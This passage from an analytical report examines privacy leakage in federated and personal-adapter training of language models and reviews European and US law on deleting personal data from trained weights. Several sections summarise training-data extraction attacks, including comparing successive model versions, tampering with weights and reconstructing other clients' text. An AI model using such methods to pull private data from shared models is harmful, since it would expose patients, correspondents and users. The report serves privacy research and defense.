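| Model and search | Base model | After joint training | Only the base model | Only the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2, narrower search | 2,566 | 2,568 | 405 | 407 |
| Qwen1, narrower search | 2,319 | 2,483 | 518 | 682 |
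| Qwen1, wider search | 4,919 | 5,165 | 308 | 554 |

The base version of Qwen1 produced 55.5 percent of the list in the wider search, almost the same as the headline figure. For Baichuan2, ten rounds of training on the participants' records added two details. (The Qwen1 totals here differ somewhat from those in the main results.)

After joint training, Baichuan2 produced 407 details that the base model did not, but the base model produced 405 that the trained one did not. The researchers treat the details that only a trained model produced as confirmation that it memorized them during joint training. But the software picks each answer partly at random, so even two runs of the same model would produce different details. Qwen1 gained more, 246 details in the wider search, or 2.8 percent of the list. Some of these may be real leaks, although the model also learned how these legal texts are written,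 which improves its guesses.

A second check supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced every labelled detail in the training data with asterisks and trained Qwen1 again. The narrower search found 2,017 details instead of 2,034, including some that no longer appeared in the training data. Hu and colleagues suggest that Qwen1's original training data included these public court documents and that the labelling missed some details. Lucky guesses are a third explanation. Of the three, only the missed labels would involve a leak between participants.

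The researchers also tested two models that they say had not been pretrained on Chinese legal documents. After a single round of joint training, the attack found 23.0 percent of the list with one and 26.4 percent with the other. This is decent evidence that pretraining does not fully explain the results, but it does not rule out guessing, and the researchers give no base model figures for these two.

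The best control would be a model that the other four clients trained without the victim, like the reference models that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues report no such model, so their experiment shows that an attacker can produce many of the victim's details but does not show that the victim's participation exposed them.

### Completing another participant's email

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, simulated four clients that used full fine-tuning to train Llama models on emails from about 150 Enron employees. Training ran for 60 rounds, and the clients trained on each email only once.

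After each round, the researchers picked 100 messages from the data the clients had just used. They gave the shared model the first 80 percent of each message and compared the ending it wrote with the real one. They scored each ending with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The table shows the proportion of endings that scored above 0.95.

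| Rounds | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 31–40 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 51–60 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Each percentage covers about 1,000 messages, so the 8B model's near-perfect endings rose from about 4 to 15. Larger models leaked more, and a statistical test on the average scores confirmed this. But the 8B model's average score was 0.18, so a typical ending had little in common with the real one.

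Guo and colleagues also counted personal details by hand in the best 30 percent of the 8B model's reconstructions. The model got 44 of 118 right after round 60, compared with 14 of 84 after round 3. They describe this as an increase over the pretrained model, but the model had already trained on thousands of the emails by round 3. Some of the 44 may also have been easy to infer, since the first 80 percent of an email often contains the names and addresses that recur at the end. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that clues in the prompt had this effect when models recovered details from their original training data, across 32 languages. Models completed email addresses correctly mostly when the prompt gave most of the answer, such as the person's name, and phone numbers mostly when it included a nearly identical one. Without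 such clues, recovery fell to almost zero.

Several of the exact matches that Guo and colleagues print are routine messages, such as stock order confirmations, a holiday party invitation and a notice to all employees. These follow templates, and copies of one notice can sit in many mailboxes, so the model may have trained on the same text repeatedly even though it used each file once. The 1.5 percent figure therefore probably overstates the risk to a personal message that exists in a single copy. A comparison with similar emails left out of training would have helped settle this.

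The researchers did not designate one client as the attacker, so the sample could include the attacker's own messages. An attacker would rarely have 80 percent of someone else's email. The attack still worked with 30 percent, but less well, and it was much weaker when the researchers replaced some of the words with synonyms. With no text from the messages, 4 of 30 samples from the final model contained sensitive details that exactly matched the training data. Wang and Li found far more copying with full fine-tuning than with adapters, so this result is probably weak evidence about institutions that share only adapters.

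### Why successive versions reveal more

Guo and colleagues strengthened their attack by comparing the shared model's versions from consecutive rounds. Suppose last round's model gave "me" a probability of 40 percent after the words "please call" and gave "Marta" 5 percent, while this round's model gives them 41 and 15 percent. "Me" is still more likely, but the probability of "Marta" has tripled, which suggests that someone has just trained on a message about calling Marta. The attack favors words whose probability has risen, so the model is more likely to write her name.

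Brzozowski and colleagues used the same idea when they compared an adapted model with its base model. Consecutive versions give a sharper signal because they differ only by one round of training. Both versions already reflect the general style of Enron emails, so that style largely cancels out, leaving the messages from the latest round.

On average, the comparison raised similarity by about 10 percent when the attacker had no text to start from, and by 13.4 percent for the 8B model when the attacker had the first part of the message. The paper's introduction gives 21.4 percent for the same model, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain was small on Reddit comments, which are short and varied.

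Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, that models from intermediate training rounds can leak more than the finished one, because a model partly forgets earlier text as training continues. Their attacker reconstructed up to 63 percent of sensitive strings, such as phone numbers, without interfering with training, and up to 71 percent by sending in altered weights. These figures are for an attacker who knows the text before each string and adjusts the model to bring out what it memorized, so they are close to a worst case.

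### What the defenses cost

Guo and colleagues tested four defenses, and each reduced leakage:

- Adapters kept similarity low in the 1B and 3B models throughout the training, but these models also learned little from the data. The 13B model began to leak soon after training started, and the 8B model did so later.
- Differential privacy clearly reduced leakage in the 3B and 8B models, but they fitted the data less well. Reducing the noise improved the fit and brought back some of the leakage.
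- A penalty for moving too far from the starting model had the same drawback, and a stronger penalty both protected more and cost more.
- Starting from a model already trained to avoid harmful or sensitive output reduced leakage but did not stop it, especially when the attacker compared versions.

The researchers conclude that strong protection and good performance are hard to combine. However, they measured performance by the loss on the training data. Memorizing training messages lowers this loss, so a defense that works will appear to hurt performance even if the model is just as useful on new text.

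*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* gives a more useful estimate because it tested the models on medical exam questions. Three clients trained for five rounds on medical questions and answers mixed with real medical records that the researchers had planted. Llama 2 7B scored 49.3 percent on the exam questions with an adapter and 51.1 percent with full fine-tuning, while a Mistral model of the same size scored 60.8 and 60.2 percent. Adapters therefore reduced memorization with almost no loss of accuracy. The base models completed fewer than 0.06 percent of the planted passages exactly, so guessing had little effect on the results. The experiment is therefore better evidence of real leakage than the one on Chinese court records, even though the attacker had to know the text that came before each passage.

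### Why 56.6 percent and 1.5 percent are not comparable

Hu and colleagues counted a short detail as recovered if it appeared at least once in 45 million answers. If a model produces a detail with probability p in each answer, the probability that it appears at least once in N answers is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 45 million answers, this reaches 56.6 percent when p is about 1 in 54 million, so a detail can count as recovered even though the model almost never produces it.

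Guo and colleagues made one attempt per message and counted an ending only if it was almost entirely right, so longer endings were harder to recover. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90 percent will write a three-token name correctly 73 percent of the time, but a fifty-token passage only 0.5 percent of the time. The same model could easily produce both headline figures.

The first figure overstates leakage between participants, because the base model does almost as well. The second can understate leakage for a person whose phone number appears in an otherwise inaccurate ending. Neither is the probability that a particular person's data leaks.

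### Whether more participants reduce leakage

Neither group varied the number of clients. Averaging does dilute each one's contribution, but a participant can undo part of this. It knows its own update, so with n equally weighted clients it can calculate

n(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) − Δ_own = the sum of the other clients' updates

With two clients, this sum is exactly the other client's update, even under secure aggregation. With five clients, the attacker has the sum of four updates, and the question is how well it can separate the texts that produced them.

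*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) tested an attack of this kind on a small model of 160 million weights, using sentences of at most eight tokens. The attack recovered 43.2 percent of the sentences when 64 clients contributed eight each, and 40.8 percent when four clients contributed 128 each. Both cases combine 512 sentences, so the amount of text in the combined update seems to matter more than the number of clients. Four hospitals that train on many records between exchanges may therefore be about as well protected against this attack as 64 that train on few. Recovery fell sharply for long texts.

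Evidence is mixed on whether joint training leaks less than pooling all the data. The study with planted medical records found less memorization with joint training in most cases. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found no clear difference with three clients. They prompted the shared model with one client's text and searched the output for passages resembling another's. The match rate was 0.05 percent for summaries of scientific papers and 1.45 percent for conversations between patients and doctors. These rates include paraphrases, and one example is a list of common complaints such as high blood pressure and high cholesterol, so many matches may be ordinary medical language. The study with planted records is the better test because it measures copying of specific text.

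Four or five institutions poorly represent millions of phones in other ways too. An institution takes part in every round, so it sees every version of the model, and the model trains on its records repeatedly. Memorization grew with each round in the study with planted records, and a Gboard phone takes part in only a few rounds. A leak also has fewer possible sources among institutions. If one of five courts finds a stranger's name in the model's output and the name is a real leak, it came from one of the other four, whereas a name from a keyboard model could have come from any of millions of phones.

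Noise can hide single records, as in the Munich study, but it cannot hide a whole hospital among a few others. If five hospitals have 20,000 patients each, each patient is hidden among 100,000 people. An unusual treatment that only one hospital offers, and that appears repeatedly in its records, would get much less protection.

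## When the law requires deletion from a trained model

A patient who suspects that a jointly trained model has kept details from their medical letters cannot search or edit its weights, but can demand that the hospital delete their data. In the European Union, the GDPR grants this right only for *personal data*, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The letters plainly qualify. If the weights trained on them do not, the hospital can delete the letters and keep the model, with no further obligation to the patient.

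### Whether weights are personal data

In July 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued that trained language models are not personal data. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), was meant to prompt debate and guide companies and public bodies. A model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training records only that "ller" tends to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. The authority treats this as a fact about German, not about any woman called Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has counted IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or to something the person owns. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

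The Hamburg authority knew that researchers had made fine-tuned models reproduce training text, but argued that, under the court's case law, a way of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. It reasoned that extraction takes expertise, may be a crime in Germany, and requires the training data, since otherwise nobody can tell a real detail from an invented one. The authority concluded that people cannot demand erasure from the model itself, only from the inputs and outputs of the product built around it, and that a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

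The argument from tokens would apply equally to a text file, which also stores "Müller" as a row of numbers, none of which reveals anything about Mia by itself. The test should be whether the numbers together can reproduce the fact. If fine-tuning makes a model likely to complete "mum's door code is" with "4417", the weights have recorded something about one family's door, not about English. The argument from effort is better, but it fits a huge model trained on much of the web more than an adapter trained on one person's messages. Ran and colleagues needed only the adapter, the public base model and a suspected text. A former partner can recognize a true message without the training data. The authority was right, though, that a plausible detail in the output does not prove memorization, as the base models' guesses at Chinese court records showed.

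*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, replies directly to the Hamburg view. It treats the prompt as the key to identifying a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely someone is to use an identifying prompt in a given application. On this view, the same adapter could be personal data for a jealous acquaintance but not for a stranger.

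In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, rejected any blanket answer. The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so such models "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be "insignificant":

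- that someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by statistical inference;
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they mean to.

The assessment must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use. These depend on the training data, how widely the company releases the model, what else an attacker may know, and the time, money and technology an attack would take. The company must supply the evidence, and the national authority judges each case.

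The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' model memorized a few random numbers while its average loss looked normal. If those had been patients' phone numbers, the model would have failed the test. The EDPB also wants the assessment to cover direct access to the model as well as ordinary use of the product. A hospital that shares an adapter with three others would have to consider what those three could do with the file.

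The EDPB treats models designed to provide data about the people they learned from as a separate category. Its first example is a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic the voice, which it says cannot be anonymous. An adapter trained to write messages in its owner's style is similar, so it would probably count as personal data without any test of how much it leaks. The Munich hospital's models were never meant to output names, so they would be assessed case by case. The Brazilian Gboard model has one of the best claims to anonymity among the models in the earlier sections, because its strong privacy guarantee covers every phone, not just the average one.

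The opinion does not bind courts, but a national authority that departs from it can face a binding decision from the Board. Discussion continued in Germany, where the federal data protection commissioner's (BfDI) *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) invited comments until August 31, 2025.

### California's answer

California law explicitly covers personal information in AI systems. AB 1008, passed in 2024, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which gives residents rights over the personal information that businesses hold. The change took effect on January 1, 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. Under the amended definition, which the National Law Review reproduces, personal information can exist on paper, in ordinary digital files, and in "abstract digital formats", including compressed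 files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

The bill's mention of compression reflects the reasoning of its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to Mondaq's *California Legislature Clarifies Privacy Obligations For AI Models*, she compared text generators to data compression and warned that a business could use a language model to compress people's information. Hamburg takes the opposite view, that training turns text into general patterns. Tan and colleagues found that even small adapters can store random sequences, which gives her comparison some support. But unlike a compressed file, which can be restored in full, a model reproduces only some of its training text, often with errors.

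The word "capable" is broader than the European test because it sets no minimum likelihood, so a system that outputs a single door code in a million answers might qualify. It is also narrower because it describes a system. A company could argue that a filter blocking all phone numbers makes its system incapable of outputting them, although the weights have not changed. It is unclear how a court would treat that argument.

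Several limits in the CCPA matter more to most people than the definition does. Its right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the person who asks. If a company trains a model on Ana's messages and they mention her brother's illness, Ana has a clearer claim than her brother. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *A Mini-Guide to Making Sense of Personal Information* (2026) adds that public court records may not count as personal information, and that medical records covered by the federal health privacy law may be exempt. The act might therefore not cover a Californian version of the hospital or court experiment at all. It also applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so it does not cover an individual with an adapter on a phone.

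### What a European can demand

Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, entitles a person to have their personal data deleted if one of six grounds applies: the organization no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected or used them for; the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains; the person has objected and the organization has no overriding reason to continue; the processing was unlawful; another law requires deletion; or an online service collected the data from a child. Article 17 also lists exceptions, including freedom of expression, a legal duty to keep the data, public health, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair.

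These conditions can apply differently to a document and to a model trained on it. A hospital usually has a legal duty to keep patient records for years, so it can refuse requests to erase them. That duty does not cover a language model trained on those records to write follow-up plans, so the hospital would need another reason to refuse deletion from the model, such as the research exception. For a chat assistant, the ground for deletion is more likely to be withdrawn consent. If a user agreed to training and then withdraws consent, the earlier training stays lawful, but the company needs another legal basis to keep any of the user's data that remains in the weights.

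France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published the most detailed account of how an organization should respond. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) applies the rights of access, correction, objection and erasure to any model that fails the EDPB's anonymity test, but allows cost and technical difficulty to limit the response.

Before deleting a person's data, a developer has to find it in the model. An engineer cannot trace one person's contribution through the weights, so the CNIL suggests that developers query the model or run attacks such as membership inference. It also lets them ask the person for help, such as prompts that bring out the details. Membership inference attacks like those of Ran and colleagues miss most training texts if they have to avoid false alarms, so a negative result would show little. A patient also cannot look for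 revealing prompts in a model that only hospital staff can use. If the developer can neither confirm nor rule out memorization, the CNIL recommends telling the person so.

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy. A company may retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. The GDPR gives it one month to respond to a request and lets it take two more if the request is complex. Google's newer system took three weeks to train an English Gboard model, so retraining within the deadline is possible for small models. After retraining, the developer should give its users the new version and encourage them to delete the old one.

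If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts filters that stop the product from outputting the data, provided the company shows that they work and that users cannot get around them. It prefers a general rule, such as masking any private person's details, to a list of people who complained. A list can reveal who is on it. For example, if a chatbot answers questions about everyone in a town except three people, anyone who tries enough names will learn who those three are.

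A filter protects a person's data from customers of a hosted chatbot, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so it offers no protection from someone who has the model file. In an earlier announcement, the CNIL described robust filters as a way to keep the use of a model from involving personal data. This is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's instruction to consider direct access, unless the company can also show that outsiders are unlikely to get the weights. Whether unlearning could replace retraining is both a technical and a legal question. The EDPB mentions unlearning among possible safeguards but does not endorse any method.

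Two of the CNIL's examples show how it weighs the interests. In the first, a public figure wants to be removed from a large language model that draws on many public sources and describes politicians' roles accurately. The company may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In the second, a model built to help insurers was trained on real claims, and a claimant finds that certain questions make it reveal the amount of their settlement. The company must in principle offer a solution. The hospital model is much more like the insurance model than the public chatbot, since its information is private and the model is small.

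By the same reasoning, a company would find it hard to justify refusing to delete a personal adapter. The adapter is a few megabytes of weights trained on a few thousand messages, so it is easy to delete and takes little compute to train again. A deletion request from someone else in the messages is harder to meet. Suppose Ana's friend Ben asks the company that hosts her adapter to remove what he wrote to her. The company would have to retrain the adapter without Ben's messages, which it can do only if it still has the others. The CNIL does not require developers to keep training data just to be able to retrain, so a company that has deleted the messages to protect privacy may have to choose between using a filter and deleting Ana's adapter.

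The CNIL also warns that a request a company can refuse today because no workable technique exists may succeed once one does.

### Adapters that people keep to themselves

Ben may have no claim under the GDPR if Ana trained the adapter on her own phone and the adapter never left the device. Article 2 excludes processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The regulation's introduction lists private correspondence and address books as examples. A model that helps Ana answer her friends, and that learned only from messages she already had, seems close to both examples. No court appears to have applied the exemption to a model's weights, so this is an argument by analogy.

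The Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it held that a Swedish church volunteer could not rely on it after putting details about her colleagues on a public web page. In 2014 it held that a Czech homeowner's security camera was not a purely personal matter, because it also filmed the street. By the same logic, Ana would lose the exemption if she published her adapter, even if she thought it harmless. The exemption would never have covered a therapist who trained an adapter on notes about clients.

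The exemption covers the individual but not the companies that supply the tools. Under the regulation's introduction, those companies remain subject to the law even when their customers act privately. In the design by Zhong and colleagues, the phone uploads the user's text before training, so the company running the server would have to answer requests from Ana, and probably from Ben, about that text. If an app did everything on the phone and its maker received nothing, the maker would have no data to delete, and it is doubtful whether it would be responsible for the adapter under the GDPR.

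The law exempts such an adapter because of who holds it, but the adapter can still do harm. If someone steals Ana's phone, the thief can try everything that Ran and colleagues tried. Before the theft, Ben can ask only Ana to erase his data.

### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already made companies destroy trained models, under its general power against unfair and deceptive business practices and, in the Kurbo case, under the law on children's online privacy. Lawyers call this remedy *algorithmic disgorgement*, because the company has to give up what it built with data it should not have used.

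| Year | Company | What it did | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Collected Facebook users' data under false pretenses | The data and any algorithms that came from it |
| 2021 | Everalbum, a photo storage app | Used customers' photos to develop face recognition and misled them about it | Models and algorithms developed with those photos |
| 2022 | WW International, for its children's weight-loss app Kurbo | Collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
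| 2023 | Ring, a maker of home cameras | Let staff view private videos and used them to train algorithms without consent | Models and algorithms derived from the videos it had wrongly reviewed |
| 2025 | Alipay, a Chinese payment company | Built a customer score from data that a Korean app sent without users' consent | The scoring model |

The last order came from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which had also fined the maker of Iruda. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app, had given Alipay data on about 40 million people. Alipay used it to build a model that scored how likely customers were to have too little money in their accounts when Apple collected its payments, though fewer than a fifth of these people used Kakao Pay to pay Apple. In January 2025 the commission fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won (roughly $4 million), fined Apple as well, and ordered Alipay to destroy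 the model.

A model that turns a customer's history into a single score is unlikely to reveal anyone's records. The commission did not need to show that it could, because it objected to how Alipay had obtained the data. The same is true of the American orders. Everalbum, WW and Ring settled, and Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, did not contest its case, so the FTC never had to prove that the weights contained anyone's information. Its orders apply equally to a model that has memorized nothing and one that reproduces its training data.

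European law gives more weight to whether the model still contains personal data. The EDPB accepts that an authority can order a company to erase a whole dataset or the model itself if the company trained the model unlawfully and milder measures, such as erasing part of the data, are not possible. But if the company makes the model anonymous before using it further, and can prove it, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the later use. A successful removal method could therefore let a company keep a model in Europe that the FTC would want destroyed.

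None of these orders answered one person's request. Customers whose photos Everalbum had used benefited when the company deleted its models, but only because the FTC brought a case on behalf of everyone. The FTC's 2023 action over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant came closer to enforcing individual requests. The agency accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings and failing to fully carry out parents' deletion requests. Amazon paid $25 million and agreed not to use data covered by such requests to create or improve its products. The agreement keeps deleted recordings out of future training but did not require Amazon to remove them from models it had already trained.

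### Proposals and rulings up to December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the change as establishing that data would not necessarily be personal even if it could be used to identify someone. The Commission wanted to reflect a September 2025 Court of Justice ruling that data with names replaced by codes is personal in some circumstances but not all. For trained weights, much would depend on whose ability to identify people counts. A website that hosts thousands of adapters usually cannot tell whose messages trained them, although an adapter owner's former partner might. Under the narrower definition, the website could have argued more easily that the files were not personal data in its hands.

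The EU member states rejected the proposed new definition in the GDPR. A February 2026 draft removed it, as IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reported, and the governments' agreed position of October 21, 2026, keeps the old one. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), published by the German news site netzpolitik.org. The position would introduce new rules on pseudonymization, with the EDPB advising on when it protects people well enough. A working paper from the Council of the EU, where the governments meet, would also move the phrase about means "reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's introduction into a new article. This would give the EDPB's test for models a firmer legal basis, because the test relies on that phrase.

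The GDPR largely forbids the use of sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or political opinions, without a specific exception. In another part of the package, the Commission proposed an exception for developing and operating AI. Companies relying on it would have to remove any sensitive data they find in their training sets "or in the AI system or AI model" (text reprinted in Council of European Dentists, 2026). If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. One example the Commission gave, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is data "memorised" in a model that would have to be re-engineered to remove it.

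This wording assumes that personal data can be inside a model, which Hamburg denied. It also creates a duty that applies even if no one requests deletion. In practice, companies would be in about the same position as under the CNIL's approach, with removal as the rule and filters as the fallback. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary, criticizes the proposal for offering little guidance on how to erase sensitive data from a trained model and for leaving "disproportionate effort" vague. The proposal would also help the hospital less than it seems, because the duty applies to sensitive data that enters a model despite precautions. The Munich researchers fine-tuned on medical letters on purpose and would need a different exception.

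The governments' version would also let companies train on personal data without consent if they have a *legitimate interest* that outweighs the individual's. People would keep the right to object, and that right would matter more to those whose data is used in training, because a successful objection is one of the grounds for erasure under Article 17. None of this is law yet, and negotiations with the governments can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

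The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on whether people can have their data erased from a model's weights. The closest judgments come from copyright law, and they conflict. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce almost word for word. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that storing them as probabilities was still copying. A week earlier the High Court in London had found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs it was trained on, because its weights did not store them. The evidence differed, since the Munich judges had outputs that matched the lyrics. Neither judgment decides what counts as personal data, but a patient who could show a German court the hospital's model completing their own letter could cite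 the Munich ruling as a precedent.

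## Keeping each user's data in a component that can be deleted

If the weights trained on one person's text are in a separate file, a company can answer a deletion request by deleting that file, so it matters less whether weights count as personal data. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, April 2026) describes an assistant designed around this idea. All three work at Microsoft AI, but the assistant is a research design, not a product.

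### What belongs to everyone and what belongs to one user

The base model stays frozen and serves all users. Four shared adapters add knowledge of computer security, programming, data queries and general questions. The researchers trained these on collections of subject matter, such as about 76,000 security examples, and not on users' conversations. Everything specific to one person goes into a user file of 2 to 5 MB, which has three parts:

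- *Routing preferences* are four numbers, one for each shared adapter, that record which subjects the user tends to ask about.
- *Steering vectors* are lists of numbers that the software adds to the signals inside three of the model's layers to change the style of the answers, for example to make them more formal. The researchers compute them from pairs of texts that do and do not show the style.
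- A *personal adapter* of rank 4 learns from pairs of answers to favor the one this user would prefer. Training changes only the adapter's own weights, so nothing the user wrote can alter the base model or the shared adapters.

Suppose the security expert among the test users asks how to store customers' passwords. A small classifier, the router, decides how much each shared adapter should contribute. The software then adjusts these shares using the routing preferences:

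wᵢ = max(w₀ᵢ + λbᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(w₀ⱼ + λbⱼ, 0)

Here w₀ᵢ is the share the router gives adapter i, bᵢ is the user's preference for that adapter's subject, and λ, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls how much preferences count. In an invented example, the router gives security 0.3, programming 0.4, data 0.1 and general questions 0.2. If the user's preference is +0.2 for security, −0.2 for data and zero for the rest, the shares become 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0.2.

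The software combines the shared adapters in these proportions, adds the personal adapter, and applies the result to the base model. It also adds the steering vectors while the model writes its answer. The next user's question goes through the same base model and shared adapters, but with a different user file.

When the security expert asks for deletion, the software answers some general questions without loading the user file and compares the answers with stored ones from a model that has no user file. If the two sets are similar enough, the software overwrites the user file with zeros, removes it, and logs the time and the result of the check. The shared weights do not change, and no retraining is needed.

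### What the tests measured

The researchers tried the design on two base models, Phi-3.5-mini with 3.8 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They invented four users: a security expert, a casual programmer, a data analyst and a general user.

The deletion check compares how often each word appears in the two sets of answers, using the *KL divergence*:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) · log(p(w)/q(w))

Here p(w) is the frequency of word w in the new answers, q(w) is its frequency in the stored ones, and the sum covers all words. The divergence is zero when the frequencies are identical. But a model picks its words partly at random, so two sets of answers from an unchanged model still differ. The researchers measured this noise at about 0.15 and accepted any divergence up to twice that.

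Phi passed 82 percent of the checks and Llama 89 percent. The failures were false alarms, not evidence of leftover data, because neither set of answers used a user file. The pass rate depends heavily on the limit. With a limit equal to the noise, Phi passed 24 percent of the checks and Llama 17 percent, and with a limit of three times the noise they passed 97 and 99 percent. The researchers describe the scores as forming two separate groups, but the boundary they give, 0.30, is the limit they chose. The pass rate rises steadily as the limit loosens, which suggests that the scores form one continuous spread.

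They also measured *contamination*, or how much more alike two users' answers were than the shared model alone would explain. It was 0.009 for Phi and 0.049 for Llama. Each of the four users had a different subject, which Schneider and colleagues acknowledge is the easiest case. Two security experts with different tastes would be a harder test. The invented users had no secrets, only favorite subjects and style keywords, so the experiment could not have shown one user's private text appearing in another's answers.

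Personalization was modest. Answers contained an average of 1.7 of the user's style keywords with Phi and 0.6 with Llama. The researchers note that a keyword count is weak evidence of whether a real person would like the answer. They did not test which of the three parts of the user file has the most effect.

### When the deletion is complete

Schneider and colleagues base their privacy claim on the structure of the system, not on these tests. If a user's data influenced only one file, a system without that file contains nothing from the user. This reasoning is sound, and the design avoids the main problem with unlearning, which is that later training steps depend on earlier ones. But the claim holds only if no user data has reached the shared parts and no copy of the file or the data used to produce it survives.

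The check can catch a software fault that keeps applying the user's preferences when the file should be off, but it cannot detect a failure of either condition. If a developer had trained the security adapter on users' chats, the same adapter would produce both sets of answers, and its influence would cancel out. A forgotten backup would not affect the answers. The check also runs before the deletion, so it cannot confirm that the deletion happened.

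The first condition is a promise about the company's future behavior. The researchers' next step is to update the shared adapters from users' interactions, with differential privacy. Deleting the user file would then not remove everything, and the guarantee would be only as strong as the privacy budget, as with Gboard. The researchers say it is an open question whether such updates would work well in practice. The base model can also contain information about a user from the start, because developers train such models on public web pages, where the user may have posted.

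The second condition is hard to meet because a personal adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained on. When the company replaces that model, it has to retrain every personal adapter, so it has a reason to keep the training data. A deletion therefore has to cover that data, the chats it came from, all backups, and any combined adapter that a server still holds in memory. The chat assistants that failed Jarin and colleagues' deletion tests did so even though they had no adapters to track.

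Overwriting a file with zeros is not enough on flash storage, which may write the zeros to new memory cells and leave the old ones intact. A company could instead encrypt each user file with a separate key and destroy that key on request. Every backup of the encrypted file would then become unreadable at once, as long as nobody had backed up the key.

The file can leak until it is deleted. The researchers point out that their design makes theft easier in one respect, because a thief needs to copy only one small folder. Both base models in the tests are public, so the thief could load the file on their own computer and try the attacks that work on other adapters. The researchers recommend encryption, access controls and limits on how long a company keeps the files.

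### What users give up

Gboard's users benefit from each other's typing, but they could not if the shared parts learned only from subject collections. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) provide some evidence of what would be lost. They used a benchmark of seven personalization tasks, such as choosing a tag for a film as a particular user would, and trained two kinds of adapter. A *task adapter* learned from many people's records, and a personal adapter, trained on top of it, learned from one person's history.

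The task adapter alone outperformed the base model with the user's four most relevant records in its prompt on six of the seven tasks. On film tagging, its accuracy was 46.8 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for the base model. The personal adapter helped much less on most tasks. In a separate test on people with long histories, it raised film-tagging accuracy from 36.1 to 48.8 percent, but it added less than one point on the two other tasks with many questions per person. When the researchers trained the personal adapters on somebody else's film history, accuracy rose only 1.2 points, so most of the film-tagging gain came from the user's own data.

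Even that gain went mostly to a few users. Those with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points on average, while the eight users with 100 or more gained 17. In these tests, other people's data therefore helped most users more than their own did. A company that wants both benefits has to train a shared task adapter on somebody's records, and deleting a personal file doesn't remove the influence of those records from the adapter. The company could train the shared adapter on public data or the records of paid volunteers, which would keep its customers' data out of the adapter but might represent those customers less well.

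### Retraining on a phone without one conversation

Deleting a whole adapter file is easier than removing part of what the adapter learned. Suppose Ana's phone has an adapter trained on 5,000 of her messages, and she wants to remove one conversation with Ben but keep everything else. The adapter doesn't store that conversation separately, so she can't delete it without losing the rest.

The most reliable method is to delete the adapter and train a new one from the base model on the remaining messages. This is exact unlearning, and phones can now run this kind of training. *PocketLLM* (Peng, Fu and Wang, 2024) reported that a single training step for a model with 1.3 billion weights took about half an hour on a phone. Geyko and colleagues trained complete adapters for a model with three billion weights on an iPhone 17 Pro.

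They found that time and energy grow in proportion to the amount of text. Each token the phone processes in training takes about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules, and the phone goes through the user's history three times. For a history of N tokens:

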